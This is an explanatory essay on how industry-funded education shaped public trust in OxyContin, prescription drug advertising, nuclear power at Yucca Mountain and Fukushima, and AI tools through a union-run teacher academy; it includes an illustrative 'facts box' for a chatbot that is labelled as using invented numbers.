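Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. By July 2002 it had funded more than 20,000 educational programmes about pain, according to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003). Some of them earned doctors required training credits. Purdue also paid for more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to attend conferences, usually at resorts, where it recruited and trained speakers to teach their colleagues about opioids.

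In 1999 Purdue gave its sales staff 14,000 copies of a video for doctors' waiting rooms, in which pain patients encouraged others to report their pain and worry less about taking opioids. The video included the claim that opioids cause addiction in less than 1% of patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that nobody had substantiated the claim.

People who quoted such low figures often relied on a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in a medical journal in 1980. Porter and Jick had found four well-documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one dose of an opioid. Their finding tells us very little about the risk for people who take opioids at home for years. Vowles and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of patients with chronic pain and estimated that 8% to 12% became addicted, at least eight times the figure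 in the video, though the studies varied a lot. Purdue could not have quoted that estimate in 1999, but it could have said that the rate for long-term patients was unknown.

The FDA made a mistake too. OxyContin's original label said that slow release was believed to reduce the potential for abuse. FDA officials had not realised that people could defeat the slow release by dissolving the drug in water and injecting it. A doctor who distrusted Purdue and checked the official label would have found the same reassurance. In July 2001 the FDA approved a new label with its strongest type of warning.

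In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to a felony and admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers, intending to defraud or mislead. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three more felonies, two of which concerned illegal kickbacks, including payments to doctors through its speaker programme. These admissions don't mean that every course Purdue funded was false.

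### The partners in the pain campaign

Many doctors would have heard about undertreated pain from someone other than Purdue. In 1995 the American Pain Society recommended that pain become the "fifth vital sign", which staff would check as routinely as a pulse. Purdue was one of 28 companies that funded the society. Purdue also paid for nine programmes that taught hospital staff how to meet the pain standards of JCAHO, the body that accredits American hospitals. It was the only drug company that JCAHO allowed to distribute some of its educational videos.

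The campaign addressed a real problem. The World Health Organization had concluded in 1986 that most cancer patients could get relief from their pain, yet many were not getting it. Some doctors probably trusted opioids too little for those patients. But a general message that doctors worried too much about opioids also reached doctors treating back pain and arthritis, conditions for which the evidence was much weaker.

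Opioid makers kept funding advocacy groups after the dangers of opioids were well known. A Senate report found that five manufacturers gave more than $10 million to 14 advocacy groups and affiliated doctors between 2012 and 2017. Some of the companies told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, that they had set no conditions on the money and had not required the groups to promote their painkillers. That may be true, but a company that can choose groups that already agree with it doesn't need to set conditions.

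Industry funding of patient groups is also common outside the opioid business. *Industry Funding of Patient and Health Consumer Organisations* (Fabbri et al., 2020) reviewed 15 studies of how many groups take it and found estimates from 20% to 83%, depending on the country and the kind of group. Only about 27% of the funded groups disclosed the money on their websites. Four studies compared funding with the positions groups took on disputed questions, and funded groups generally sided with their sponsors. Those studies can't show whether the money changed the groups' positions or went to groups that already agreed with the sponsors, but patients reading a group's leaflet get much the same message either way.

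Purdue eventually taught more about the risks. Purdue Pharma's *medical education resource catalog* (2003) has sections on addiction and on the diversion of drugs to illegal use, including some accredited courses. Purdue also ran a website warning young people about abusing prescription drugs. These warnings are useful, but they draw attention to misuse by other people and away from what might happen to a patient who follows the doctor's instructions.

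### Did the education cause the overdoses?

Doctors wrote about 670,000 OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain in 1997 and about 6.2 million in 2002, while prescriptions for cancer pain grew only about fourfold. GAO concluded that Purdue's promotion contributed to this difference. But non-cancer pain also grew from 46% to 72% of prescriptions for Duragesic, a competing opioid, and from 42% to 65% for morphine products. Medical opinion about opioids in general was changing, and Purdue was only one of the causes. Still, Purdue may have contributed to the growth for other opioids too, because lessons about pain that named no drug could easily have increased sales of competing drugs.

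It was harder to prove that the prescriptions led to deaths. GAO could not determine whether OxyContin abuse was worse where more of the drug was available, because the data on abuse were too poor. A Purdue spokesman took this as support for the company, saying there was no clear indication that its marketing had led to abuse (KFF Health News, *Purdue Pharma Made Improper Claims Regarding Painkiller OxyContin, GAO Report Says*).

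*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2022) later provided much better evidence. When OxyContin went on sale, five states required doctors to use special triplicate forms to prescribe drugs like it. Purdue expected the forms to put doctors off, so it marketed the drug less there. Overdose deaths then rose much more slowly in those five states than in the rest of the country. This comparison is convincing evidence that OxyContin's arrival and marketing caused deaths. It can't show how many of them were due to courses and videos, because sales visits and the supply of pills also differed between the states.

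Research on drug-company information for doctors in general has a similar limit. Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues (2010), in *Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, reviewed 58 studies. In 38 of them, doctors who received more company information prescribed the promoted drugs more often, while 13 found no link. Of the ten studies that looked at the quality of prescribing, five linked company information to worse prescribing, four found no link and one had mixed results. Henry (2010), in *Doctors and Drug Companies*, emphasises that the review found no evidence of improvement. A later review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, reached similar conclusions about quality and cost.

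Most of these studies only observed doctors, and companies don't choose doctors at random. Purdue sent its sales staff to the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, so its visits would have been correlated with heavy prescribing even if they had changed nobody's mind. This could exaggerate the apparent effect on how much doctors prescribe, but it less obviously explains why no study found the clear improvement in quality that defenders of sponsored education would predict.

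### When patients ask for a drug

Supporters of advertising to patients say that it teaches people about diseases and treatments. *Critical Test of the Beneficial Consequences of Lifting the Ban* (Schulz, Crosignani and Petrocchi, 2023) describes this as a frequent industry argument. Kravitz and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known experiment on what happens when patients act on such messages. They sent actors to 152 American doctors, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which patients were actors. In 298 visits, the actors described symptoms of either major depression, for which antidepressants are a standard treatment, or an adjustment disorder, which is a milder reaction to a stressful event. There is little evidence that antidepressants help with adjustment disorders.

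Some actors mentioned an advertisement and asked about Paxil, a brand of antidepressant. Others mentioned a television programme about depression and asked whether a medicine might help. The rest made no request. The table shows the share of actors prescribed any antidepressant. The last column applies the sensitivity formula to the doctors, counting a prescription for depression as a hit and one for an adjustment disorder as a false alarm.

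| The patient's request | Prescribed for major depression | Prescribed for adjustment disorder | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Any medicine | 76% | 39% | 0.99 |
| Paxil | 53% | 55% | −0.05 |

Both kinds of request made doctors more likely to prescribe antidepressants when they were needed. Actors portraying major depression received at least minimally acceptable care (an antidepressant, a referral or an early follow-up visit) 56% of the time if they asked for nothing, 90% if they asked for Paxil and 98% if they asked for medicine without naming a brand. The trial is good evidence that patients often miss out on treatment when they don't raise the subject.

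But when patients asked for Paxil, doctors prescribed antidepressants as often to those who probably didn't need them as to those who probably did. The general request also increased unneeded prescribing, from 10% to 39%, although doctors distinguished between the two conditions about as well as without a request. Each percentage is based on about 50 visits, so doctors' slightly better judgment after a general request could easily be due to chance.

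Kravitz and colleagues varied what patients said, not which advertisements people saw, so the trial doesn't show how many viewers go on to make a request. It also tested only explicit requests. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients more often influence doctors in subtler ways, such as how they describe the problem.

The best case for advertising comes from the economist Bradley Shapiro, who compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of American television market borders in *Promoting Wellness or Waste?* (2022). People on the two sides are similar but see different numbers of antidepressant advertisements. People in counties with more advertisements started antidepressant treatment more often and missed less work. Shapiro estimated that the gain in wages was much larger than the cost. He had earlier found that advertising one antidepressant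 also increased sales of its competitors.

Shapiro's result is what one would expect if many people with depression go untreated. But the method can't show whether viewers learned how well antidepressants work or who needs them, and the result may not apply to drugs that people already overuse.

Critics cite more studies, but weaker ones. In a September 2025 fact sheet on the harms of drug advertising, the US health department (HHS) said that doctors were 17 times more likely to prescribe a drug if the patient had asked for it. That figure comes from a survey, and patients who ask for a drug are often the ones who need it. Critics also cite more worrying research, which suggests that companies often spend their advertising money on drugs with less therapeutic value. A drug that clearly beats its competitors may need less advertising, because doctors prescribe it anyway. If so, viewers could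 learn only true things about each drug and still hear most about drugs that deserve less attention.

### Fair balance and what it misses

American drug advertisements must give a "fair balance" between a drug's benefits and its risks. *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains the rules for print and television. A printed advertisement must include a "brief summary" of the side effects and of who shouldn't take the drug, which can run to several pages. A television advertisement needs only a "major statement" of the main risks if it also tells viewers where to find the rest, which lawyers call "adequate provision". Television advertising became practical in 1997, when the FDA explained that a website and a telephone number, among other things, would satisfy this requirement.

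The FDA doesn't normally approve advertisements in advance. Companies submit them when they first use them, so a misleading one has usually reached the public before the agency sees it. In 2001 the FDA received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material, and in 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee such material. One OxyContin video, which the FDA later said appeared to minimise the drug's risks, was in use for about three years before Purdue submitted it.

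Purdue did not have to submit the waiting-room video for review because it contained no information about OxyContin, so the video's claim about addiction was exempt from review too. Companies can still run campaigns that describe a disease and urge people to see a doctor without naming a drug, and these campaigns don't have to list side effects. They can do real good, and the general request in Kravitz's trial was a response to something similar. But a company that sells the main treatment for a disease gains almost as much from such a campaign as from a branded one.

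On September 9, 2025, President Trump ordered the government to regulate drug advertising more tightly. HHS called adequate provision a "loophole" and said that the FDA would remove it, enforce the existing rules aggressively and watch social media more closely, including paid influencers and AI-generated health content. The FDA had sent three enforcement letters in 2023, compared with more than 130 a year in the late 1990s. *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%* (Rijo, 2026) cites a television trade body's count of 296 FDA letters about promotional material between the announcement and the end of September 2026. Of the 212 formal warning letters among them, 98% concerned digital promotion, mostly drugs' own websites.

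The rule has moved slowly. The FDA planned to publish a proposal in December 2026 and then take comments, usually for 60 to 90 days, so television advertisements still follow the old standard. In April 2026 the agency also asked Congress for more power over advertisements that lack fair balance or create a misleading impression. It called such advertisements "frequently misleading and confusing to consumers and patients," according to a critique of the request in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

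Most television advertisements would become too long to be affordable if they had to include the whole brief summary. The administration says the change "does not constitute a ban", according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). But Zywicki (2026), in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, points out that the FDA itself expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". He objects that patients would lose useful information and that the surviving advertisements would be full of confusing jargon. Public Citizen petitioned the FDA for an explicit ban in July 2026, arguing that neither new rules nor stricter enforcement can prevent the harm.

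Zywicki makes a good point about jargon, and the FDA used to share the worry. According to the law firm Cooley, the agency was concerned in 2015 that the major statement was often too long, which could make viewers understand less and take important risks less seriously. Reading out every risk would make this worse. The rule could also push companies towards campaigns that name no drug, since those would still need no warnings.

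An advertisement can satisfy fair balance without stating how often the drug works. Viewers might hear that a pill lowers the risk of a stroke and can cause bleeding, with equal time for each, and still not know whether it prevents a stroke in one patient in 10 or one in 1,000.

### The drug facts box

Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two American doctors, designed the drug facts box to supply those numbers. This one-page table compares the benefits and harms for people who took the drug with those for people who took a placebo or another treatment. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, gives the example of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its box shows that, in the two main trials combined, patients on the drug did no better than those on placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning. It also gives the number who had swelling or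 bleeding in the brain.

*Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials of drug facts boxes. All participants saw advertisements for two drugs, one group with the usual brief summaries and the other with drug facts boxes.

In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better than the other. Seventy percent of those with the boxes recognised this, compared with 8% of those with the brief summaries. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of those with the boxes chose the better one, compared with 31% of those with the summaries. The boxes raised people's opinion of the better drug relative to the other, so trust matched the drugs' effectiveness more closely rather than rising or falling in general.

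The second trial had 219 participants and covered two drugs that prevent heart disease and strokes. Among people who saw the boxes, 72% correctly stated how much one of the drugs, a statin, reduced the risk, compared with 9% of those who saw the brief summaries. In the brief-summary group, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit at least tenfold, even though the advertisement they saw was legal and included all the required warnings.

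These effects are large partly because the brief summaries didn't contain the same facts as the boxes, so people who read them had little chance of getting the numbers right. *Risk communication in tables versus text* criticizes earlier research on fact boxes for this, because such comparisons don't show how much the table itself helps. That may not matter much to a regulator, since the present rules require neither the numbers nor the table. The participants were also choosing imaginary treatments, and people with real heartburn might listen to their doctor or go by the price.

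Others have been more cautious about the evidence. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that only two small trials met the standards of a guideline on health information, which made no clear recommendation. Since then, *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* has reported a randomised test of leaflets that included such boxes. A standard leaflet lists headaches as a side effect but not how many people get them on a placebo, so readers can't tell how many the drug causes.

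### What a facts box for AI would need

A facts box for a chatbot would need a comparison group too. A score of 75% on a test doesn't tell people whether they would do better without the chatbot. Suppose researchers asked 200 people to find out whether they qualified for a housing benefit, and randomly gave half of them a chatbot and the other half the government's website. The box might look like this, with invented numbers:

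| Out of 100 people | Website | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the right answer | 60 | 75 |
| Gave up or stayed unsure | 30 | 5 |
| Were sure of a wrong answer | 10 | 20 |

The chatbot helps more people here but also misleads twice as many. Someone might prefer it if they can easily get a second opinion, but might not if they would lose their home over a mistake. An advertisement could mention only the first row and still be true.

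Someone would have to repeat the trial after each big update to the model. That would be expensive, though a trial like this one takes days, while a drug trial can take years. Choosing the tasks would be harder. The FDA approves a medicine for particular uses, and a box can cover those. A chatbot has no list of approved uses, so an outside body could choose common tasks and those where mistakes do the most damage.

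Schwartz and Woloshin could fill in their boxes because the law makes companies give the FDA trial results before they sell a drug. A chatbot maker can usually release a model without running any such trial, which would leave many of the boxes empty unless a law or a large customer, such as a school system, demanded the data. A rule modelled on those for drug advertising would also miss any course that names no product. A company could teach people that "AI" is good at explaining medical results without mentioning its own chatbot, and it would not have to give them any figures.

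## What nuclear outreach did to public trust

For much of what nuclear companies have told the public, there is no good measure of reliability to compare people's trust with. A drug company can give a medicine to thousands of people and count how many it helps, but nobody can test for a reactor meltdown or a leaking waste store that way. Commercial reactors have had only a handful of serious accidents since the 1950s, and spent fuel stays dangerous for far longer than anyone has kept records.

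Experts and the public also tend to mean different things by risk. The Council of State Governments' *Public Involvement in Radioactive Waste Management Decisions* (1994) explains that scientists mean the probability of an event and its consequences, while other people also care whether they chose the risk and whether it is familiar. In one survey, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as riskier than smoking, driving or handguns. They were badly wrong if they meant that it kills more people, but they may not have misjudged its reliability at all if they meant that it frightens them more because they can't see or refuse it.

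American officials have mostly complained that the public trusts nuclear power too little, but investigators of the 2011 Fukushima accident concluded that Japan's power companies and regulators had trusted it too much.

President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace programme in 1953 to promote nuclear power. *Introduction* (2026), from a ten-year review of Fukushima, describes how Japan's leaders presented nuclear power as a "dream energy". Many people remained afraid despite the publicity. In surveys from the Atoms for Peace years, about a quarter of Americans were afraid of nuclear power, and two thirds immediately thought of destruction when they heard the word "atom". Officials also went too far in reassuring the public. They told Americans that fallout from weapons tests was harmless, but independent researchers then found that it would slightly increase everyone's exposure to radiation.

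### The campaign for Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, the only candidate for a permanent underground store for America's spent nuclear fuel. The Department of Energy was to run it, and roughly three in four Nevadans opposed it. In 1991 a trade group, the American Nuclear Energy Council (ANEC), paid for a campaign called the Nevada Initiative to change their minds. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) judged the campaign a fiasco in *The Nevada initiative*.

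The plan had a budget of $8.7 million over three years. *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (1991), an article in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter hostile to the project, quoted leaked documents about the plan. The president of a power company wrote that the plan should move opinion "from that of opposition to at least neutrality, positive at best". The consultants promised that advertising would provide "air cover" for politicians who wanted to discuss what Nevada might get in return for the site.

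*Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995) describes the television advertisements, which a popular former sportscaster narrated. One showed a train ramming a lorry carrying a waste cask, to demonstrate that the cask would survive. In others, Department of Energy scientists explained that nuclear waste would not explode. ANEC's vice-president testified that the purpose was strictly "to inform and educate the public".

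Decision Research, the polling firm where Flynn, Slovic and Mertz worked, surveyed more than 500 Nevadans soon after the advertisements began (Reno Gazette-Journal, *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project*, 1991). Nearly half of those who had seen the advertisements said they didn't believe them. The following summer, Mushkatel and Pijawka surveyed 701 people in the Las Vegas area (*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions*, 1992). WISE News Communique (1994), an antinuclear newsletter, reported a later poll.

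| Survey | Opposed the site | Ads made them more favourable | Ads made them less favourable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Research, autumn 1991 | 74% | Under 15% | 32% |
| Mushkatel and Pijawka, summer 1992 | 74% | 3.3% | Almost 41% |
| State-commissioned poll, reported 1994 | 69% | 10% | Almost 30% |

The last two columns are weaker evidence than they look. In 1991 almost a third of those who had seen the advertisements said they had become less supportive, yet total opposition had barely changed since before the campaign. Many of these people had probably opposed the site already and were expressing annoyance. The 1992 figures measure trust in the government's plans, not support for the site. Together with the 60% who reported no change, they add up to 104%, so at least one of these percentages is wrong. More than half of the 1992 interviews also took place after an earthquake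 12 miles from Yucca Mountain.

The state's nuclear waste office, which monitored the project for a state government that opposed it, commissioned the 1992 and 1994 surveys. Decision Research had also worked for the office. The surveys are still good evidence that the advertisements failed to win people over, but the evidence that the advertisements backfired is much weaker.

### Why Nevadans didn't believe the advertisements

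Flynn and colleagues give three reasons the campaign failed: its managers misunderstood the controversy, were caught trying to manipulate opinion covertly, and lacked the trust they needed to talk about risk.

The leak certainly hurt the campaign. Newspapers reported the vice-president's testimony alongside the plan to hire local reporters to present the industry's side to their colleagues. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied the advertisements with a character called Ron Ditto, and a restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the cask tests. But Stauber and Rampton date the leak to a few weeks after the first survey, so it can't explain why so many people disbelieved the advertisements from the start.

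The managers were partly right about what worried people. Mushkatel and Pijawka found that 69% of people saw serious risks in transporting the waste, compared with 54% for the repository itself, so a film about a cask in a train crash addressed a widespread fear. But the strength of the cask had no bearing on whether the government had chosen the site fairly, and 56% thought it had not. Congress had dropped the rival sites in Texas and Washington state, whose representatives were much more powerful than Nevada's.

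Distrust of the Department of Energy probably mattered most. Before the campaign, Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans. Their paper, *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990), found that respondents' willingness to accept the site depended partly on whether they trusted the department to manage it safely. There was good reason to distrust the department. In 1973 a tank at Hanford, a government weapons plant in Washington state, leaked 115,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid over 51 days before anyone noticed. The man responsible for interpreting the monitoring data had left it unread on his desk for six weeks. A task force that the energy secretary set up concluded that distrust of the department's activities was "not irrational".

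Putting the department's scientists in the advertisements was therefore a poor choice. Respondents to Mushkatel and Pijawka's survey rated how much they trusted different sources of information about the site on a scale from 1 to 10. University scientists averaged 6.4, the utilities' scientists 4.7 and the federal government 3.9. About 46% said they would be likely to change their view if a neutral source told them the risks were lower than they thought. People's predictions of their own reactions are unreliable, but these suggest that many opponents would at least have listened to a neutral source.

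Nevada's politicians also took a side, campaigning against the site. In an earlier study, people who trusted state and local officials more also saw greater risks in the site, which suggests that the state's campaign had some effect. Many experts thought the danger was tiny. Slovic, Flynn and Layman's *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste* quotes one who called high-level waste disposal "a non-risk". Nevadans could have been wrong about the site's geology but right to distrust the Department of Energy, and the industry's campaign treated both as the same problem.

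The department relied on reassurance for years afterwards. *Why DOE's Messages on Transportation Don't Resonate*, a later review, concluded that the department's five main messages to the public about moving the waste probably did little good and could even increase concern.

### Choosing the poll question

Both sides in Nevada could cite a poll in their favour. In February 1993 ANEC's pollsters found that 82% of 750 people thought the state legislature should start discussing benefits for hosting the site. Two other surveys at the same time found that most Nevadans still opposed the site. A University of Nevada, Las Vegas survey that year found that 55% supported the study of the mountain then under way.

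All these results can be accurate. In the 1992 survey, 74% of people opposed the site but 71% thought the government would build it whatever Nevada did. Someone who expects to lose may well want compensation, and may want scientists to study the mountain in the hope that they will rule it out. A sponsor can get a useful answer without a loaded question, by asking a fair question about benefits and not asking about consent.

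Open questions left less room for this. In 1991 the industry's public relations arm hired Gallup to ask Americans what came to mind when they heard the word "radiation", and 60% mentioned something negative, such as cancer or bombs. Decision Research, working for Nevada, asked people for their first thoughts about an underground nuclear waste store, and 60% of the answers were negative. The questions differed, but two sponsors with opposite interests both published results that showed a lot of fear.

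The gap between recent polls is harder to explain. In 2023 Bisconti Research, whose founder had polled for the industry for decades, found that 76% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy. Gallup asked an almost identical question that year and found 55%. Pew asked a different question, about building more nuclear plants, and found 57% in favour. The wording of Bisconti's and Gallup's questions can explain little of the 21-point gap between them. Other possible explanations are that Bisconti surveyed people online and Gallup by telephone, and that earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers. Anyone tracking the effect of a campaign should therefore compare results from the same pollster over time.

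### Japan's safety myth

For decades, Japanese power companies and the government told the public that nuclear plants were safe. In Futaba, a town beside the Fukushima Daiichi plant, a sign over the main street described nuclear power as the energy of a bright future. Some of the publicity was deceptive. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Kyushu Electric had employees email a televised public briefing, posing as ordinary citizens who supported restarting two of its reactors. Later that year, a government-appointed panel found that Japan's nuclear regulator had asked power companies to bring supporters to public meetings.

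Many Japanese use the phrase "safety myth" for the belief that a severe nuclear accident could not happen in their country. The people who ran and regulated the plants held this belief too. According to Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*, a government panel concluded in July 2012 that this belief was why the power companies and the government had "failed to see the danger as reality".

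Japan's parliament also set up an independent commission, the first in its constitutional history, which reported in NAIIC (2012). Its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could have foreseen and prevented. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes his explanation that the government had entrusted regulation to "the same government bureaucracy responsible for its promotion". The regulators put off new rules and let companies apply rules voluntarily. A citizen who distrusted the advertising and relied on the regulator instead would have been no better informed.

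### How reassurance discouraged preparation

The best account of how public reassurance affected safety is the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) by TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. It explains that TEPCO finished a set of measures against severe accidents in 2002 and then did little to improve them. Japan's power companies strongly opposed a government proposal to make such measures compulsory, because they feared the cost and feared that new requirements would help people suing to cancel a plant's permit.

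TEPCO's message that its plants were safe also made it reluctant to acknowledge new risks. It believed that admitting a need for more protection would make it "very difficult to explain that current nuclear power stations were sufficiently safe". Its staff thought that if they announced a newly discovered risk, regulators and local people would demand excessive measures, and perhaps a long shutdown.

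This made it easier to ignore warnings. In 1999 a flood at the Le Blayais plant in France caused a loss of power. TEPCO's staff looked into why the flood walls had failed and decided that Japanese plants were designed for the worst conceivable conditions. They overlooked how easily a flood could cut off all of a plant's power. In 2004 a tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at a plant in India, and TEPCO took no immediate action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of the site to fire or explosion. TEPCO missed the order. At Fukushima, workers had to improvise much of what it required, pumping in water from fire engines and using temporary batteries to read gauges.

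It is hard to say how much of this was due to reassurance. TEPCO also blames cost, extra work, weak technical skills and managers who cared more about keeping reactors running. Any of these alone might have delayed better protection. TEPCO had a reason to sound contrite in 2013, because critics had dismissed its previous report as self-justification. But the company gained nothing legally by admitting that it could have prevented the accident, so the admission deserves some weight.

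Requiring companies to discuss accidents might reduce the problem. American operators must tell people living near a plant, in advance, what to do in an emergency. *Speak no evil* points out that this requires them to acknowledge certain risks. They would then find it hard to claim that an accident is impossible.

Openness with the public can also conflict with candour inside the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects each plant every two years, and plants with high ratings can get cheaper liability insurance. The institute shares its findings with its members but not the public, because it thinks secrecy encourages people to admit problems. Secrecy may well make the plants safer, but it leaves their neighbours unable to tell a good plant from a bad one. The National Research Council suggests that managers could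 publish summaries.

TEPCO did not announce until May 24, 2011, that a core meltdown had occurred in March, and it acknowledges that its slow and inaccurate statements caused mistrust around the world. It now says that there is "no absolute safety" in nuclear power. By late 2013 every reactor in Japan was shut. In February 2023, an Asahi Shimbun poll found majority support for restarts for the first time, at 51%. Electricity prices had risen sharply by then, so people may have wanted the power without trusting the companies any more than before. One of the main questions of the ten-year review, according to *Conclusion* (Suzuki, 2026), is whether regulation has overcome the safety myth.

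### Tours and visitor centres

Nuclear organisations also invite the public to visit. To help calm fears in Nevada, the Department of Energy offered tours of Yucca Mountain to any American over 14 and ran a special programme for students. TEPCO had a visitor centre near its second Fukushima plant, which it reopened in 2018 as a museum about the accident, with an apology.

A tour can correct some false beliefs. Someone who visits Yucca Mountain can learn that no waste is there yet and see how dry the place is, but can't find out whether a cask will still be sound in 10,000 years. Visitors also choose to come, so a proper test of a tour's effect would have to assign places at random, as would a test of rides in self-driving cars.

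Visitors to Fukushima Daiichi could usefully have asked how high a wave the plant could withstand. TEPCO originally designed it for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the highest on record there, and later raised the figure, but the 2011 wave was more than twice the revised height. A guide who told visitors where the emergency generators were, and what would happen if water reached them, would have taught them about the plant's limits. Visitors might have left with less trust, and TEPCO's managers might have had to answer difficult questions.

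### Why Finland and Sweden found willing towns

Finland and Sweden found municipalities that agreed to take their spent nuclear fuel. Finnish law lets a municipality refuse a nuclear facility, but in 2000 Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 to accept the waste store. In Sweden, Östhammar's council consented in 2020, and the national government approved the project in 2022.

Outreach by the waste companies can't be the whole explanation. SKB, the Swedish company, also studied sites and explained its plans in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå. Residents voted against letting the work continue in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB went elsewhere. The company, the regulator and the municipal veto were the same as in Östhammar. But Östhammar, like Eurajoki, already had a nuclear power station, which provided jobs and made the industry familiar. People there may also have had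 years of evidence about how the operators behaved.

The veto probably also mattered because a town that could refuse had less to lose by letting SKB in to talk. SKB's departure from Malå showed other towns that it would respect a refusal. Nevada also had a veto, but Congress could override it and did so in 2002, as most Nevadans had expected.

Independent scrutiny in Sweden was also unusually visible. In January 2018 the radiation safety authority recommended approving the store, but on the same day an environmental court said the evidence on its copper canisters was not yet good enough. Public money had helped environmental groups study the plans and argue against them, so residents could hear the strongest objections from people who had the means to investigate them. Nobody can say how much each of these measures contributed, because there are only two countries to compare and both did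 all of them together.

Whether a project goes ahead can also depend on whose consent is required. Near Yucca Mountain, one small town put up a sign welcoming tourists to the "Home of Yucca Mountain", but the state as a whole stayed firmly opposed. If the decision had belonged to the nearest town, as in Finland, the project might have gone ahead. The federal government has since asked states to volunteer to host new nuclear sites that could include waste disposal, and the Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects welcomed a search that "starts with state buy-in". Consent doesn't show that trust is calibrated, because a town can accept a risk it has misjudged if the jobs are good enough.

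### The industry's best reply

Defenders of nuclear power can answer much of this by comparing its death rate with those of fossil fuels. Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 2.8 for gas and 24.6 for coal. The figures cover accidents and air pollution, and the nuclear figure includes deaths from Chernobyl, Fukushima and the Fukushima evacuation. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely, but even if the true nuclear rate were ten times higher, it would be about a ninth of the gas rate and an eightieth of the coal rate.

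Anyone who thinks nuclear power has killed more people than coal per unit of electricity trusts nuclear power far too little. That mistake can be deadly, because a country that replaces a reactor with coal will have more deaths from air pollution. Teaching people how the death rates compare would improve their judgement, even if a nuclear company paid for the lesson.

However, the figures are averages over many countries and decades, so no one can use them to judge whether a particular company is ready for a particular flood. In February 2011 they would have been slightly more favourable to nuclear power than they are now. Someone in Futaba who had learned them would have been right to prefer nuclear power to coal, but would have learned nothing about the height of TEPCO's sea defences.

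## What AI companies' campaigns say and what is known of their effects

AI companies' education programmes are newer than the nuclear and drug campaigns, and most public information about them comes from the companies and their partners. This information is enough to work out who pays for the programmes, who writes the lessons and what some of the lessons contain, but the programmes' effect on trust is much harder to determine.

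### The teachers' academy

The National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) set up with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, plans to train 400,000 teachers over five years, about one in ten American teachers. AFT expects them to reach more than 7.2 million students. The $23 million budget is about $58 a teacher. OpenAI says its share is $10 million, including $2 million in computing, engineering and technical help instead of cash.

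The union runs the academy, and teachers do most of the training. In May 2026 AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum, as Sparks reported in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check that, but the companies' funding clearly hasn't stopped the union from disagreeing with them. On the same day Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools and a new tax on large technology companies. Under her plan, the federal government would also develop teacher training that is independent of AI developers, so she presumably doesn't think an academy they pay for is enough.

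*Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a training day in New York where about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. A Microsoft team leader explained that teachers could make invented answers less likely by narrowing the information an agent draws on. The teachers said agents worked best on tasks with clear rules and sources they already trusted. This could help with tracking, because it gives teachers a reason to trust an agent more on a field-trip letter than on an unusual behaviour problem. Some experts also warned that teachers who let an agent write to parents may remember less about their pupils, which checking the letters for mistakes would not reveal.

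Weingarten said that people who use AI more are less afraid of using it. As with rides in driverless cars, that doesn't show whether they were too afraid to begin with.

The companies took longer to accept the union's rules on privacy and safety. According to Education Week, Microsoft signed a legally binding agreement in September 2026, while the union was still negotiating with the other two companies. Anthropic followed in November, as Sparks reported in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude* (2026).

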